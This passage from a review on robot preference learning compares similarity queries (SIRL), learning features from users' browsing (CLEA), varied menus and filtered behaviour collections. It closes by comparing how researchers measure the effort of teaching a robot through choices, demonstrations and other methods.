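The pair is now closer together, the odd one out is further away, and this answer has no further effect unless other answers disturb the arrangement. In a real system, the software changes the network's parameters instead of moving the points directly, so the points for handovers that nobody has judged also move. This is how the network generalises from a limited number of answers.

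The margin prevents the network from reducing the loss to zero by giving every behaviour the same embedding. With a margin of 1, identical embeddings produce a loss of 2 for every answer.

This loss treats all answers as correct, so a careless answer moves the points as much as a careful one. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), a fairness paper that also names robotics as an application, models similarity answers with the same kind of noisy choice rule that robots use for preferences, so errors are most likely when the two distances are nearly equal.

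Once the network has learned the features, SIRL freezes it. The robot then learns each user's reward from ordinary choices between two behaviours.

### Tests with simulated users

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe each path. The simulated users cared about the distance to each of the three objects and the final angle of the robot's hand. In JacoRobot, an arm moves over a table near a laptop and a person. Four features mattered there: the height above the table, how upright the hand stayed, the horizontal distance from the laptop, and the distance from the person. Positions in front of the person counted as closer than positions at their side.

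Each method compressed a behaviour into six numbers. The methods differed in how they trained the network:

| Method | Training data |
|---|---|
| SIRL | 100 to 1,000 similarity answers |
| SinglePref | The same number of choices, all from one user who weights every feature equally |
| MultiPref | The same number of choices, divided among 10 or 50 users with different weights |
| VAE | The behaviours alone, which the network learns to compress and rebuild |
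| Random | None |

The researchers measured *feature error* by freezing each network and checking how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted the true features. They measured *preference accuracy* by adding 20 new simulated users, training a reward for each on 10 to 190 choices, and counting how many further choices that reward predicted.

SIRL had the lowest feature error in GridRobot and, with enough data, in JacoRobot. With 1,000 similarity answers, it also had the best preference accuracy in both, but with only 100 answers its accuracy in JacoRobot was no better than chance. Training the network to reconstruct behaviours before the similarity training improved preference accuracy in GridRobot but reduced it in JacoRobot, where the network has to reproduce 2,037 correlated numbers.

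The researchers were surprised that a random network often did better than one trained on earlier users' choices. All the networks except SIRL's could keep changing while they learned a new user's reward, so a random network started from scratch. A network trained on earlier choices started with features that fitted those users, perhaps by coincidence, and this bias was worse than no training. Dividing the choices among more users didn't reliably solve the problem, because each user then contributed fewer answers. With 50 users, for example, 1,000 choices come to only 20 each, and in GridRobot the 50-user version had a higher feature error than the random network.

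The simulated users gave SIRL ideal answers. They calculated the true features of all three behaviours and always picked the closest two, which is the relationship SIRL's loss is designed to reproduce. Even so, Bobu and colleagues stress that SIRL's learned features were better aligned than the alternatives but not perfectly aligned.

### Tests with ten people

The researchers then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from a university campus, most with a technical background. They removed the person from JacoRobot, kept two features (height above the table and distance from the laptop), and explained both to the participants. On screen, participants could replay each motion, see its path and rotate the view.

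Each participant answered 100 similarity queries. The researchers then assigned them a preference, such as keeping the arm high because there was smoke in the kitchen, and each participant made 100 choices based on it. One network learned its features from all 1,000 similarity answers. The researchers used 70 of each participant's choices to learn that person's reward and the other 30 to test it. They compared this network with a random one, which was the best realistic alternative in the simulations.

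| Measure | SIRL compared with random features | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature error | About half | < .0001 |
| Accuracy on participants' own choices | Higher | .025 |
| Accuracy for a participant whose similarity answers the network never saw | Higher | .043 |
| Accuracy on simulated choices | Higher | < .001 |

The improvement in predicting choices was much smaller than in simulation. Noise in people's choices may partly explain this, since both methods did slightly better when simulated users made the choices. The network may also have mixed the two features together, since SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose assigned preference involved both.

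The third row is the most encouraging for everyday users, because accuracy was almost the same for people who had given no similarity answers as for those who had. A new user might therefore be able to skip the similarity questions and rely on other people's answers.

But the study can't show that similarity answers are more useful than choices, because none of its networks learned features from participants' choices. It compared SIRL's network, which had learned from 1,000 extra answers, with a random network that had learned from none. The evidence comparing similarity answers with choices comes from the simulations. The researchers also knew both features in advance, so an engineer could have written them by hand. The study shows that people's similarity judgements can recover features the designers already had in mind, which is easier than discovering one they had overlooked.

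### Why the questions are hard to answer

Bobu and colleagues concede that SIRL can take hundreds of answers. They don't consider this unreasonable for features that serve many users and tasks, and suggest dividing the work among many people and selecting more informative questions. Collections of similarity judgements about objects are far larger. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, which still cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets. People can compare pictures of objects at a glance, but they have to watch a robot's motion. If each query showed three nine-second handovers, 100 similarity queries would involve 45 minutes of video.

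Some participants also found the flat screen misleading and judged the same motions differently from different angles. The researchers attribute this to showing a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions and call for better interfaces.

The questions were harder still when both features changed at once and participants had to trade them off. Participants also took longer on some triplets than on others, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that software could give slower answers less weight. They also propose building the feature space in stages, so that later questions can focus on specific features.

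Ding and colleagues do something close to this. Their system searches for a collection of solutions that are both good and varied, for example ways for a robot arm to reach different points. Such searches normally need a hand-written definition of variety. Here a network learns one from similarity judgements, first of randomly generated solutions, which are often poor, and then of the better solutions the search finds. On robot-arm and maze tasks, the search matched one that used hand-written definitions and clearly outperformed methods that learn variety without human judgements. These tests measured the variety and quality of the solutions, not whether the later questions are easier for people. The method could still help preference learning by producing the varied behaviours a robot needs before it can ask users any questions.

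A more basic objection is that Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to consider. They admit that they almost "engineered" the participants' representation and would like to study people who already live with a robot and know what they want from it. That would be a fairer test, but it would leave out newcomers, who may not yet know which differences will matter to them.

Dennler and colleagues have people design signals for a robot, a task in which tastes vary widely, instead of assigning them preferences. They object that answering similarity queries is a proxy task that takes conscious effort, which users may have little motivation to make. They keep SIRL's symmetric loss but apply it to the behaviours that people select or ignore while browsing.

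### Whose idea of similarity?

Crowdsourcing divides the work among many people but assumes that they share a representation. Even people who use the same features can give opposite answers if they weight them differently. For example, given three handovers (one slow and close, one slow and wide, and one fast and close), one person may pair the two slow ones and another the two close ones. No arrangement of the handovers as points in the representation fits both answers, and with a margin of 1, their combined loss can't fall below 2.

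This disagreement does little harm. The best compromise puts the slow, close handover equally far from the other two, so the space still represents both speed and clearance, and each user's choices can set the weights later. A worse problem arises if one person cares about a feature that everyone else ignores, such as motor noise. The others will pair quiet handovers with loud ones whenever their speed and clearance match, and their answers will train the network to treat such pairs as the same. The ten participants' answers could not reveal this problem, because they had all heard about the same two features.

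One person's judgements may not fit a single distance either. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity depends on context and can be asymmetric, so that people judge A to be more like B than B is like A. A distance is the same in both directions. The paper also cites later work by Robert Nosofsky, who found that distances can match human judgements very well if the importance of each dimension changes with context. For a robot, this suggests keeping the learned features and varying their weights with context, for example between a full mug and an empty one.

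Research on images has applied the same idea to individuals. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts from a network that learned 1,792 image features from the similarity judgements of many people. It keeps those features fixed and uses one participant's judgements of 100 images to estimate how much weight each feature has for that person. These weights can tailor the shared representation to one person, but they can't add a feature the network never learned.

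*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) fits one reward to each cluster of users rather than to each user, because each person provides only a few noisy answers. It first learns shared features from everyone's recorded behaviours, without using their preferences. This needs less from each person than SIRL does, but the features come from the robot's motions and may not match what people notice.

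### Other ways to learn what matters

SIRL's inputs were positions and rotations, but robots in homes will often have to work from camera images. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* criticises earlier work on human-aligned features, including SIRL, on this point. *What Matters to You?* (2023) also works with images, but uses people's preferences instead of similarity judgements to adapt a network's visual features.

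Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, try to get similarity information from rankings. When someone ranks three videos, their method trains the network to place the middle one closer to the best than to the worst. This avoids asking for separate similarity judgements, but a ranking doesn't show which of the other two the middle video is more like. If a user who cares only about speed ranks handovers with speeds of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 from best to worst, the middle one is much more like the worst. The resulting features also depend on the user's preferences, a dependence that SIRL was designed to avoid.

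Recent work increasingly lets users say what matters. Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the feature space, and the software splits each behaviour's embedding into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. The software then fits the choice mainly using the part along the direction. In the toy-box example, it attributes the choice to size rather than colour, even though every large box was red. When the researchers swapped the colours in a simulated test, rewards learned with reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from the comparison methods.

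*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to edit the list of features directly. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In simulated navigation, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00, the best possible score, when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing feature. The new method can make all three kinds of edit and earned consistently higher rewards than the alternatives.

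A sentence about the laptop can replace many similarity answers if the user can name the problem. Bobu and colleagues designed similarity queries for cases where people can't break down what they care about into separate concepts. Someone unsettled by the way the robot's elbow swings out during a handover may only be able to say that the handover looks odd, but they can still pair it with another that looks odd in the same way.

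## Why does a small menu hide what the robot can do, and does browsing help?

Users who answer preference or similarity queries can judge only the behaviours the robot shows them. If no menu contains a certain kind of handover, they can't pick it, and they won't ask for it if they don't know the robot can do it.

In their work on exploratory actions, Dennler and colleagues argue that much of the field treats teaching a robot as *information retrieval*, in which the user knows what they want and the system only has to find it. Newcomers more often do exploratory search, because they don't yet know what the robot can do or what they would like it to do. In *Supporting Exploratory Search*, White, Kules and colleagues (2006) give the example of someone who wants to find classical music they might enjoy but doesn't know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like. This person has no good query to type,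 so they start with a tentative one and browse from there.

In *Exploratory Search*, Marchionini (2006) writes that looking up a fact suits strict turn-taking, where a person asks and the system answers. People who search in order to learn need continuous control over what they see, because they spend much of their time scanning, comparing and revising what they are looking for. Preference queries also use turn-taking, but the robot asks, the user answers, and the robot decides what comes next.

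Marchionini also points out that a restaurant menu makes ordering easier for the diner but limits what the restaurant offers. A diner can usually read the whole menu before ordering, whereas a robot's user sees three options at a time and may not know how many others there are.

### Does the user need to see everything?

A defender of menus can reply that users don't need to see everything. If the robot learns from a few menus that someone wants slow handovers with wide clearance, it can apply those preferences to its whole collection and offer a handover the user has never seen. On this view, showing fewer behaviours is an advantage. According to Merker and colleagues (October 2026), robots select informative queries to minimise the comparisons a person must answer. A robot that needs only five menus of three shows at most 15 behaviours.

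The reply works if users already have a preference about every feature that matters and only have to express it. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, assume instead that people who don't know the available options construct their preferences while learning about them. In their example, a student looking for housing at first asks only for a low rent. The search tool offers a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, and she realises that she wants somewhere unfurnished. It then suggests an apartment 14 minutes from the university, and she adds that she wants to live within ten minutes of it. The tool then finds her best option, an unfurnished studio five minutes away for 600 francs.

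Asking her direct questions could have led the tool to a worse recommendation. If its first question had been whether she preferred a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said "apartment", because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The tool would then have recommended an apartment instead of the studio.

A robot's behaviour can be even less familiar to users than renting a flat. Dennler and colleagues describe a home robot that looks for lost items. A dog owner might enjoy a robot that wanders as if following a scent and barks when it finds something, while another user would prefer it to scan the room methodically and chime. The dog owner may not think of barking until they hear the robot do it. If none of the menus includes a bark, the robot has little reason to suggest one based on the owner's answers.

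### How much of the collection fits in the menus?

The study by Dennler and colleagues used a collection of 8,184 behaviours for the robot Kuri: 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. Its 25 participants designed four signals, each with a video, a sound and a head movement, so they had twelve parts to choose. They answered an average of 15.3 menus of three behaviours, which could show at most 46 different behaviours, or 0.6% of the collection. That is fewer than four options per part on average.

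Suppose a user would love 21 of the 2,125 head movements, about 1% of them. A menu of three random movements has a 3% chance of including at least one, while a page of 100 has a 64% chance. Seeing every head movement would take 22 pages of 100 or 709 menus of three, and the menus would take over five hours at the 27 seconds participants took per menu.

These figures exaggerate the problem in some ways. Many files in a large collection may be near-duplicates, and a robot that selects its menus well can show more variety than random selection would. The menus could have shown participants at most 46 files, but participants could also browse the collection, so they may have seen more.

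### A tool with both menus and browsing

Dennler, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The RoSiD Tool*, describe the interface used in this study. Its name is short for Robot Signal Designer. Users can design each part of a signal in two ways:

- **Menus:** the tool shows three videos, sounds or head movements, and the user picks the best or says that none of them is what they are looking for.
- **Browsing:** the tool lists up to 100 options, which the user can scroll through, filter by keyword and try out on the robot.

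The tool uses a person's answers to the menus to sort the browsing list, so someone who starts with a few menus should find more suitable options near the top when they switch to browsing.

Participants designed four signals for a Kuri robot with an added screen and a backpack. The signals meant that the robot was ready for a command, was searching, had the item in its backpack, or had found the item but couldn't carry it. Participants could use either interface for as long as they liked. They then did a word-search puzzle. Some of its words were on labels attached to objects around the room, so they had to send the robot to find them. An experimenter steered the robot, which used the signals the participants had designed.

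All 25 participants made signals they liked, and their median rating on a standard usability scale was 75 out of 100, which the researchers describe as between "good" and "excellent". This rating covers the whole tool, so it doesn't show whether people liked browsing more than menus. Participants tended to favour one or the other, but they differed on which.

People took significantly longer to design their first signal than the other three, whichever signal came first. Dennler and colleagues had predicted this and interpret it as a sign that the tool is easy to learn. People may also have had to find out what the robot could do before designing their first signal, then reused that knowledge for later ones. The times alone can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that people became less patient.

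The 2024 and 2025 papers report the same number of participants, ages and tasks, so they appear to describe the same session. The 2024 paper gives 5,912 videos instead of 5,192, perhaps a typo, but the menus show less than 1% of the collection either way.

### Was browsing quicker?

The 2025 paper reports how participants divided their time. It defines an *exploratory action* as using the real robot to try a behaviour from the browsing list.

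| Average per participant | Menus | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or exploratory actions | 15.3 | 72.7 |
| Time for each | 27 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Total time | 415 seconds | 654 seconds |

Participants took 27 seconds to answer a menu and nine seconds for each exploratory action while browsing. But each menu contains three behaviours, so both methods took nine seconds per behaviour. In total, participants spent over 50% more time on browsing than on menus.

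Exploratory actions may also be useful to the user while revealing little about which signal they want. Someone who picks a sound from a menu of three has preferred it to two known alternatives, but someone who tries a sound from the list may like it or may only want to know what it is. Dennler and colleagues report that some of the behaviours people tried seemed unrelated to the signal they were designing, and that people generally tried them to learn more about what the robot could do.

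Participants also chose freely between the interfaces. Those who browsed a lot may have been more curious, or may have already had an idea and typed it into the search box. Some may have used the menus to get a rough idea and then browsed for the details. A fair comparison would randomly assign each person to one interface, give everyone equal time and measure how much they liked the result.

Viappiani and colleagues used a measure that would suit such an experiment. After people chose an option using the team's tool, they reviewed all the options and could switch. The fewer people who switch, the less the tool has hidden from them. Nobody could review 8,184 behaviours, but a hundred would be manageable.

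The timings do show that people were willing to browse. They could have stopped whenever they were satisfied, but they spent an average of eleven minutes exploring and tried 73 behaviours. This willingness matters for learning features because users may be reluctant to do proxy tasks such as answering similarity queries.

### Learning features from what people try

Marchionini describes a similar reluctance in document search. Asking people which results are relevant is a powerful way to improve the next set of results, but people often won't take the extra step. Dennler and colleagues avoid asking by using *contrastive learning from exploratory actions* (CLEA), which learns features from what people do while customising the robot for themselves.

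The software divides each list that a user saw into the behaviours they tried and those they ignored. It then forms triplets by taking two behaviours at random from one group and one from the other. If a user sees A, B, C and D and tries B and D, the possible triplets are:

| Treated as alike | Treated as different |
|---|---|
| B and D | A |
| B and D | C |
| A and C | B |
| A and C | D |

CLEA trains with the same symmetric triplet loss as *SIRL*, but SIRL gets only one triplet from each question. If a user tries six behaviours from a list of 100, CLEA can form 27,636 triplets. These all come from the same six choices, so they contain far less information than 27,636 separate answers would.

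Each CLEA triplet relies on the rough assumption that two behaviours are alike if the user ignored both or tried both. But a user may ignore a siren because it is alarming and a lullaby because it is dull, or try one sound because they like it and another out of curiosity. Half of the training triplets pair two ignored behaviours. The method therefore depends on such coincidences averaging out over many lists and many people, while the distinctions that people regularly make remain.

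Some examples from the trained networks suggest that this happens. For a map-like picture that someone had chosen for the "searching" signal, the closest match using CLEA's features was another map. Features from networks trained only to compress and rebuild the pictures matched it to images with a similar square layout. For the signal that the robot had an item, CLEA's matches were pictures of containers, while the other networks' matches had nothing to do with having an item.

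### Did the features work for other people?

To test the features, Dennler and colleagues recruited 42 new participants. Each completed ten rankings of five behaviours for one signal and one kind of behaviour, such as sounds for the "idle" signal. The fifth and tenth rankings included the winners of the previous rounds, so the top choice in the last ranking could be treated as the person's overall favourite.

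The researchers compared CLEA with a random network, a large pretrained network, an autoencoder (AE) and a variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder learns features by compressing behaviours and rebuilding them, and the variational version also keeps the features close to a standard distribution. The researchers also combined CLEA with each type of autoencoder, making three versions of CLEA in total. The table shows which method did best on each of the four criteria for a good representation.

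| Criterion | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: predicting people's choices with a neural network | CLEA+AE | CLEA+AE | No clear winner |
| Simplicity: learning preferences as a weighted sum, with 8 to 128 features | A CLEA version at 4 of 5 sizes | A CLEA version at 5 of 5 sizes | A CLEA version at 4 of 5 sizes |
| Minimality: the same with only 8 features | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE | CLEA alone |
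| Explainability: having a similar example from the first session | CLEA alone | CLEA, alone or with AE | CLEA+VAE |

In the completeness results, the network using CLEA+AE features predicted about 97% of choices between videos and 94% of choices between sounds. A network trained on each person's rankings and the raw recordings, without feature learning, predicted 94% and 90%. The difference was much larger for head movements, where the two networks predicted 97% and 57%.

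However, a random network did about as well as CLEA on head movements. In the main text's analysis, CLEA, CLEA+AE and the random network all beat the other methods there, but in the appendix's more cautious analysis, no methods differed significantly. The head-movement result therefore supports using some fixed set of features, but not CLEA's in particular.

For simplicity and minimality, the researchers measured the average alignment score while the software learned from 100 comparisons. These are the scores with eight features:

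| Method | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | .13 | .27 | .05 |
| Variational autoencoder | .27 | .23 | .21 |
| CLEA | .01 | .06 | .28 |
| CLEA+AE | .32 | .26 | .08 |
| CLEA+VAE | .20 | .44 | .01 |

A different version of CLEA did best in each column, and each version did badly or lost to a simpler method in at least one other column. A designer who used CLEA alone for videos would have learned almost nothing, and one who used CLEA+VAE for head movements would have done no better. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that designers can find the right combination only by experiment. They explain the head-movement result by saying that gestures of fear and excitement involve very similar joint positions but mean different things to people. CLEA is designed to separate such gestures, but an autoencoder brings them together.

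The scores are also low, the highest being .44 out of a possible 1. Each score is an average over the learning process, so it includes the early comparisons, when the software had learned little. The researchers also did not know anyone's true weights, so they substituted the features of each person's favourite behaviour. These substitutes depend on the feature space under test, so a score of .44 in one space may not mean the same as .44 in another.

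The explainability test measured how close each person's favourite was to the nearest signal that someone designed in the first session. A robot could show that signal as an example to explain what it has learned. But no participant saw an explanation, so the test didn't measure whether people would understand one. A feature space that placed all behaviours close together would also score well.

Browsing data from 25 people helped predict what 42 other people liked, which is an encouraging result for a method that asks for no extra labels. The study did not compare CLEA with features learned from similarity queries, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a designer loses by leaving out those queries.

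Dennler and colleagues also tested whether later exploratory actions were more useful than earlier ones, since people might explore more purposefully as they approach a design they like. Training CLEA again with more weight on later actions made no consistent difference. Early exploration that looked aimless seems to have been about as useful for learning features as the later search.

### When browsing stops working

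People browsing a hundred behaviours need summaries they can take in at a glance. Dennler and colleagues used a single frame for each video, a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time) for each sound, and a graph of joint angles for each head movement. They report that participants could interpret these, but suggest that descriptions, tags or short animations might work better.

Arm movements are harder to summarise. A single frame of a handover can show how high the cup is but not how fast it is approaching. Watching 100 nine-second handovers in full takes 15 minutes, and trying one on the real arm also means putting the cup back afterwards. Dennler and colleagues say good summaries are especially necessary for walking gaits and skilled manipulation.

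Video libraries have had a similar problem. Marchionini describes the Open Video Digital Library, which lets people see what is in a collection before they look at any one video. For each video, it offers a storyboard, a fast-forward version and an excerpt. Another of his group's tools divides a collection by properties such as topic and format, and shows how many items are in each category as the user moves the mouse over it. A robot could divide its handovers by speed and height in the same way, but this would require named features, and those learned in the handover study had no names.

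CLEA also counts a behaviour as ignored when the user never saw it. Suppose someone looks at the first 40 behaviours in a list of 100 and tries six of them. CLEA records the other 94 as ignored, but the user never saw 60 of those. If the software picks two of the 94 at random, there is only a 13% chance that the user saw both. RoSiD puts the behaviours that the user's earlier answers ranked lowest at the bottom of the list, so CLEA may partly relearn that ordering. The interface could reduce this problem by recording how far each user scrolled and leaving out everything below that point.

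People's motivation to explore is likely to fade as well. Dennler and colleagues assume that people explore because the robot is new to them, and expect CLEA to work less well once the robot is familiar. Someone who found a favourite signal months ago has little reason to try 73 others. The robot would then learn most of its features from people's first days with it, and a company that added new behaviours later would need another way to get people to look at them.

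Recording what people browse also raises a privacy problem. In 2006, Marchionini expected exploratory search to produce more data about people's behaviour for companies to mine, and suggested letting those who object do more of their exploring on their own device. CLEA, however, needs the browsing records in one place because it learns from many people's browsing at once.

### Could a more varied menu do the same job?

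A small menu may hide options because it lacks variety, rather than because it is small. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all have 14-inch screens and weigh about three kilograms, so the buyer may never realise that lighter laptops exist unless the menu includes one.

Their tool therefore adds *suggestions* to the best matches, which are options that would become attractive if the user had a preference they hadn't yet mentioned. In a study with 40 people, suggestions increased the proportion who found their best option by up to 78%, for about the same effort. This strongly supports variety, but the users could also state their preferences about each attribute, such as price or distance. People who teach a robot by choosing from menus can only pick an option, and they may not know which difference led them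 to choose it.

A robot could still copy the idea by offering two behaviours close to its best guess and a third that differs in a way the user has not yet seen. Even two behaviours can show both ends of every feature. For example, one handover could be fast, high and close to the user, while the other is slow, low and far away. But a user who saw only these two might conclude that a fast handover always comes close. Three features with two settings each give eight combinations, and eight such features give 256. A user can therefore learn the range of each feature from a varied menu long before learning which combinations are possible.

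The software also needs features to measure how varied a menu is. If none of them distinguishes a bark from a chime, the software has no basis for including both. Someone scrolling through a list can notice differences that the features leave out.

*The RoSiD Tool* offers another way to improve the first menu, using other people's choices. The researchers grouped participants' final designs into clusters and picked one from each to make a menu. For each participant, they left out that person's own designs and measured how closely the best option on the menu aligned with the person's final choice. Compared with random menus, alignment was higher by .117 for videos, .141 for sounds and .132 for head movements. These menus save a newcomer time if their taste is similar to earlier users', but they won't reveal behaviours that nobody has chosen yet.

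For a robot arm with a few recognisable features, occasional suggestions in an ordinary menu are probably more worthwhile than browsing, because long motions are slow to browse. Browsing has a clearer advantage for thousands of sounds and pictures, which people can judge quickly and which differ in ways that are hard to list.

### Behaviours that nobody gets to see

Neither a menu nor a browsing list can show behaviours that are missing from the collection. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested this limit with a mobile robot that should keep off the grass. The robot's policy, the software that decides what it does next, stayed fixed while another program steered it towards the preferred behaviour. This reduced the distance driven on the lawn from 9.24 to 2.60 metres per run, but the paper notes that selecting among candidates can only produce behaviours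 that the policy already proposes. *PrefPI* (2026) aims to reach behaviours that the original policy could not produce. The robot generates a batch of attempts, the user selects the better ones, and the software uses them to change the policy before the next batch.

Designers also remove behaviours on purpose, to keep failures from obscuring what people prefer and to guard against dangerous motions. The user's choices then contain little evidence about how bad those motions would be.

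Suppose a user's weights are 2 for speed and 5 for keeping the cup upright. The robot offers a brisk handover with a speed of 0.9 and a slow one with a speed of 0.3, both with the cup fully upright at 1. The difference in reward is 1.2 however much the user cares about uprightness, so the robot learns nothing about that weight from the choice. If its estimate of the weight stays at 0, it will score a new handover that has a speed of 1.0 but tips the cup over slightly higher than the brisk one, at 2.0 against 1.8. With the user's actual weights, the new handover still scores 2.0, but the brisk one scores 6.8.

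This is harmless as long as the robot picks only from the filtered collection, where every cup stays upright, but it becomes dangerous when the robot uses the learned reward to generate or select new motions.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found a similar weakness in general-purpose reward models, which score videos of robots doing many different tasks. Developers train these models mostly on successful behaviour, because failures are costly to collect and often missing from public datasets. The researchers tested three models against human judgements of real robots. On simple tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it down, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs in the same order as people did. On tool-use tasks, they matched people on 52–62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the robot had been told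 to avoid, yet all three models gave the video high rewards.

The researchers then gave examples of failure to one of the models, which used GPT-5 to score the videos. Written descriptions of failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. The researchers selected those scores to agree with human preferences from the same benchmark, so part of the second improvement may come from giving the model some of the answers.

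Tian and colleagues studied training data for models that serve many users. Their results make it plausible that filtered menus leave a similar gap when one person teaches a robot, but nobody in their study taught a robot this way.

Filtering the list down to perfect handovers also hides from users what happens when the robot fails. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), 14 people who met a robot in person said what they would want to know about its abilities. One asked whether a failure would damage anything or anyone, and another worried about the robot dropping a soup can on a tiled floor.

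Putting spills into ordinary preference menus would bring back the problem that filtering solves. It would be better to ask about failures separately, without having the robot carry them out. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* proposes showing people synthetic behaviour so they can identify unsafe situations before the system encounters them. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (2026) builds an approximate simulator from recordings of past behaviour and collects people's judgements of what happens in it. Both depend on realistic simulation, which is hard to achieve for spilled coffee.

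Recordings of real failures may be easier to get than the public datasets suggest. *Robometer*, a reward model that learns partly from comparisons between recordings, starts from the observation that large real-world datasets contain many failed and mediocre attempts. Tian and colleagues ask companies and laboratories to stop discarding the failures that occur in routine use. A robot's maker could show a new user a few of these recordings, clearly labelled as failures, alongside the menus. The user would learn what can go wrong, and their judgements of the failures would give the robot some of the evidence that the filtered menus leave out.

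## How much work do these methods ask of users?

Showing new users recordings of failures would make teaching the robot take longer, as would any other improvement that gives them more to watch or answer. Whether such additions are worthwhile depends partly on how much work teaching already takes. Researchers measure that work in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

### What each measure misses

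| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | How often the user responds | How slow or hard each answer is |
| Time | Seconds per answer, or minutes in total | How tiring the time was, and often the practice beforehand |
| NASA-TLX | Ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance | Trade-offs that cancel out in the average |
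| Ease-of-use scale | How easy people found the system | How many easy answers they had to give |
| Error rate | Wrong answers or failed demonstrations | The effort behind the successful ones |
| Drop-out | How many people stop early | The effort of those who carry on |

Counting answers is the simplest measure of users' work, but it can mislead because some questions take longer to answer than others. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that yes-or-no ratings are quick to give, but the robot needs more of them. People needed about seven seconds to compare two walking gaits in the DAPPER study, 27 seconds for a menu in the Kuri study, and about 44 seconds per pair in a study of assistive robots described below. At those speeds, ten of the assistive-robot comparisons take over seven minutes, longer than the three and a half minutes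 needed for 30 gait comparisons.

Measures of teaching time can leave out practice and failed attempts. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students practised each way of demonstrating a task until they felt confident. They needed less practice to guide the arm by hand than to steer it remotely, a difference that the length of the recorded demonstrations would not show. Participants in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations. The paper's method reduced both teaching time and failures compared with an earlier one, but participants rated the workload the same.

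Two kinds of answer can take about the same effort but differ in usefulness. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), 20 people rated how well a robot was doing and another 20 estimated how much of the task it had completed. The sessions took about 23 and 22 minutes respectively, and workload did not differ significantly. In a second study with different participants, a robot dropped a cup at the start of making tea and went through the remaining steps without it. At the last step, the average quality rating was 91 out of 100, which on its own would suggest that the task had gone well, while the average progress estimate was 23.

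Error rates are hard to apply to personal taste because nobody else knows the right answer. Researchers can count errors only if they tell participants what to prefer, which removes the work of deciding what they want. Drop-out is also hard to interpret in a laboratory, where people may finish out of politeness or because they are paid. In Habibian and colleagues' dish-stacking study, nobody stopped answering information-gain questions early, although they were free to.

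Ease-of-use scores have a similar gap. For example, the scores Dennler and colleagues collected in the handover study don't show how long a user would need to get a satisfactory handover. NASA-TLX scores are also hard to compare across studies, because some researchers use a scale from 1 to 7, others use a scale from 0 to 100, and some change the questions.

### Choosing compared with guiding the arm

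In October 2026, Merker and colleagues compared the workload of choosing and demonstrating, using NASA-TLX ratings from two separate groups of 12 people. Both groups taught a robot to carry a coffee mug past a laptop and a person.

One group watched pairs of simulated motions on a screen and picked the better one, answering 20 questions before each workload rating. The other group had taken part in an earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, in which they held a real robot arm and guided it through the motion. After three practice demonstrations, they gave six that lasted about 17 seconds each. In both groups, the robot told people which feature it was unsure about.

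| NASA-TLX rating | Choosing | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | .002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | .205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | .658 |

Choosing was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about two-thirds of it came from physical demand, one of the six ratings averaged. The other five differed by 2.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, from about 9 points in favour of demonstrations to about 15 in favour of choices.

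The study therefore supports the claim that choosing saves physical effort. Merker and colleagues also found no evidence that choosing increased cognitive workload, but this doesn't show that choosing saves mental effort or that the two methods are equally demanding mentally.

The demonstrators were also older, averaging 28.5 years against 23.8, and worked with a real arm, while the other group watched a screen. Explanations reduced the workload of choosing in this study, so choices without them might compare less well. The comparison doesn't include how much the robot learned from 20 answers or from six demonstrations, so it can't show which method teaches more for the same effort.

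Reducing physical effort can increase mental effort. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people demonstrated three tasks by guiding a robot arm, using a joystick and making hand gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding, but participants rated its mental demand at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for guiding the arm. Wrapping a cable took 65 seconds with the joystick and 24 seconds when guiding the arm. All eight found guiding the arm easiest.

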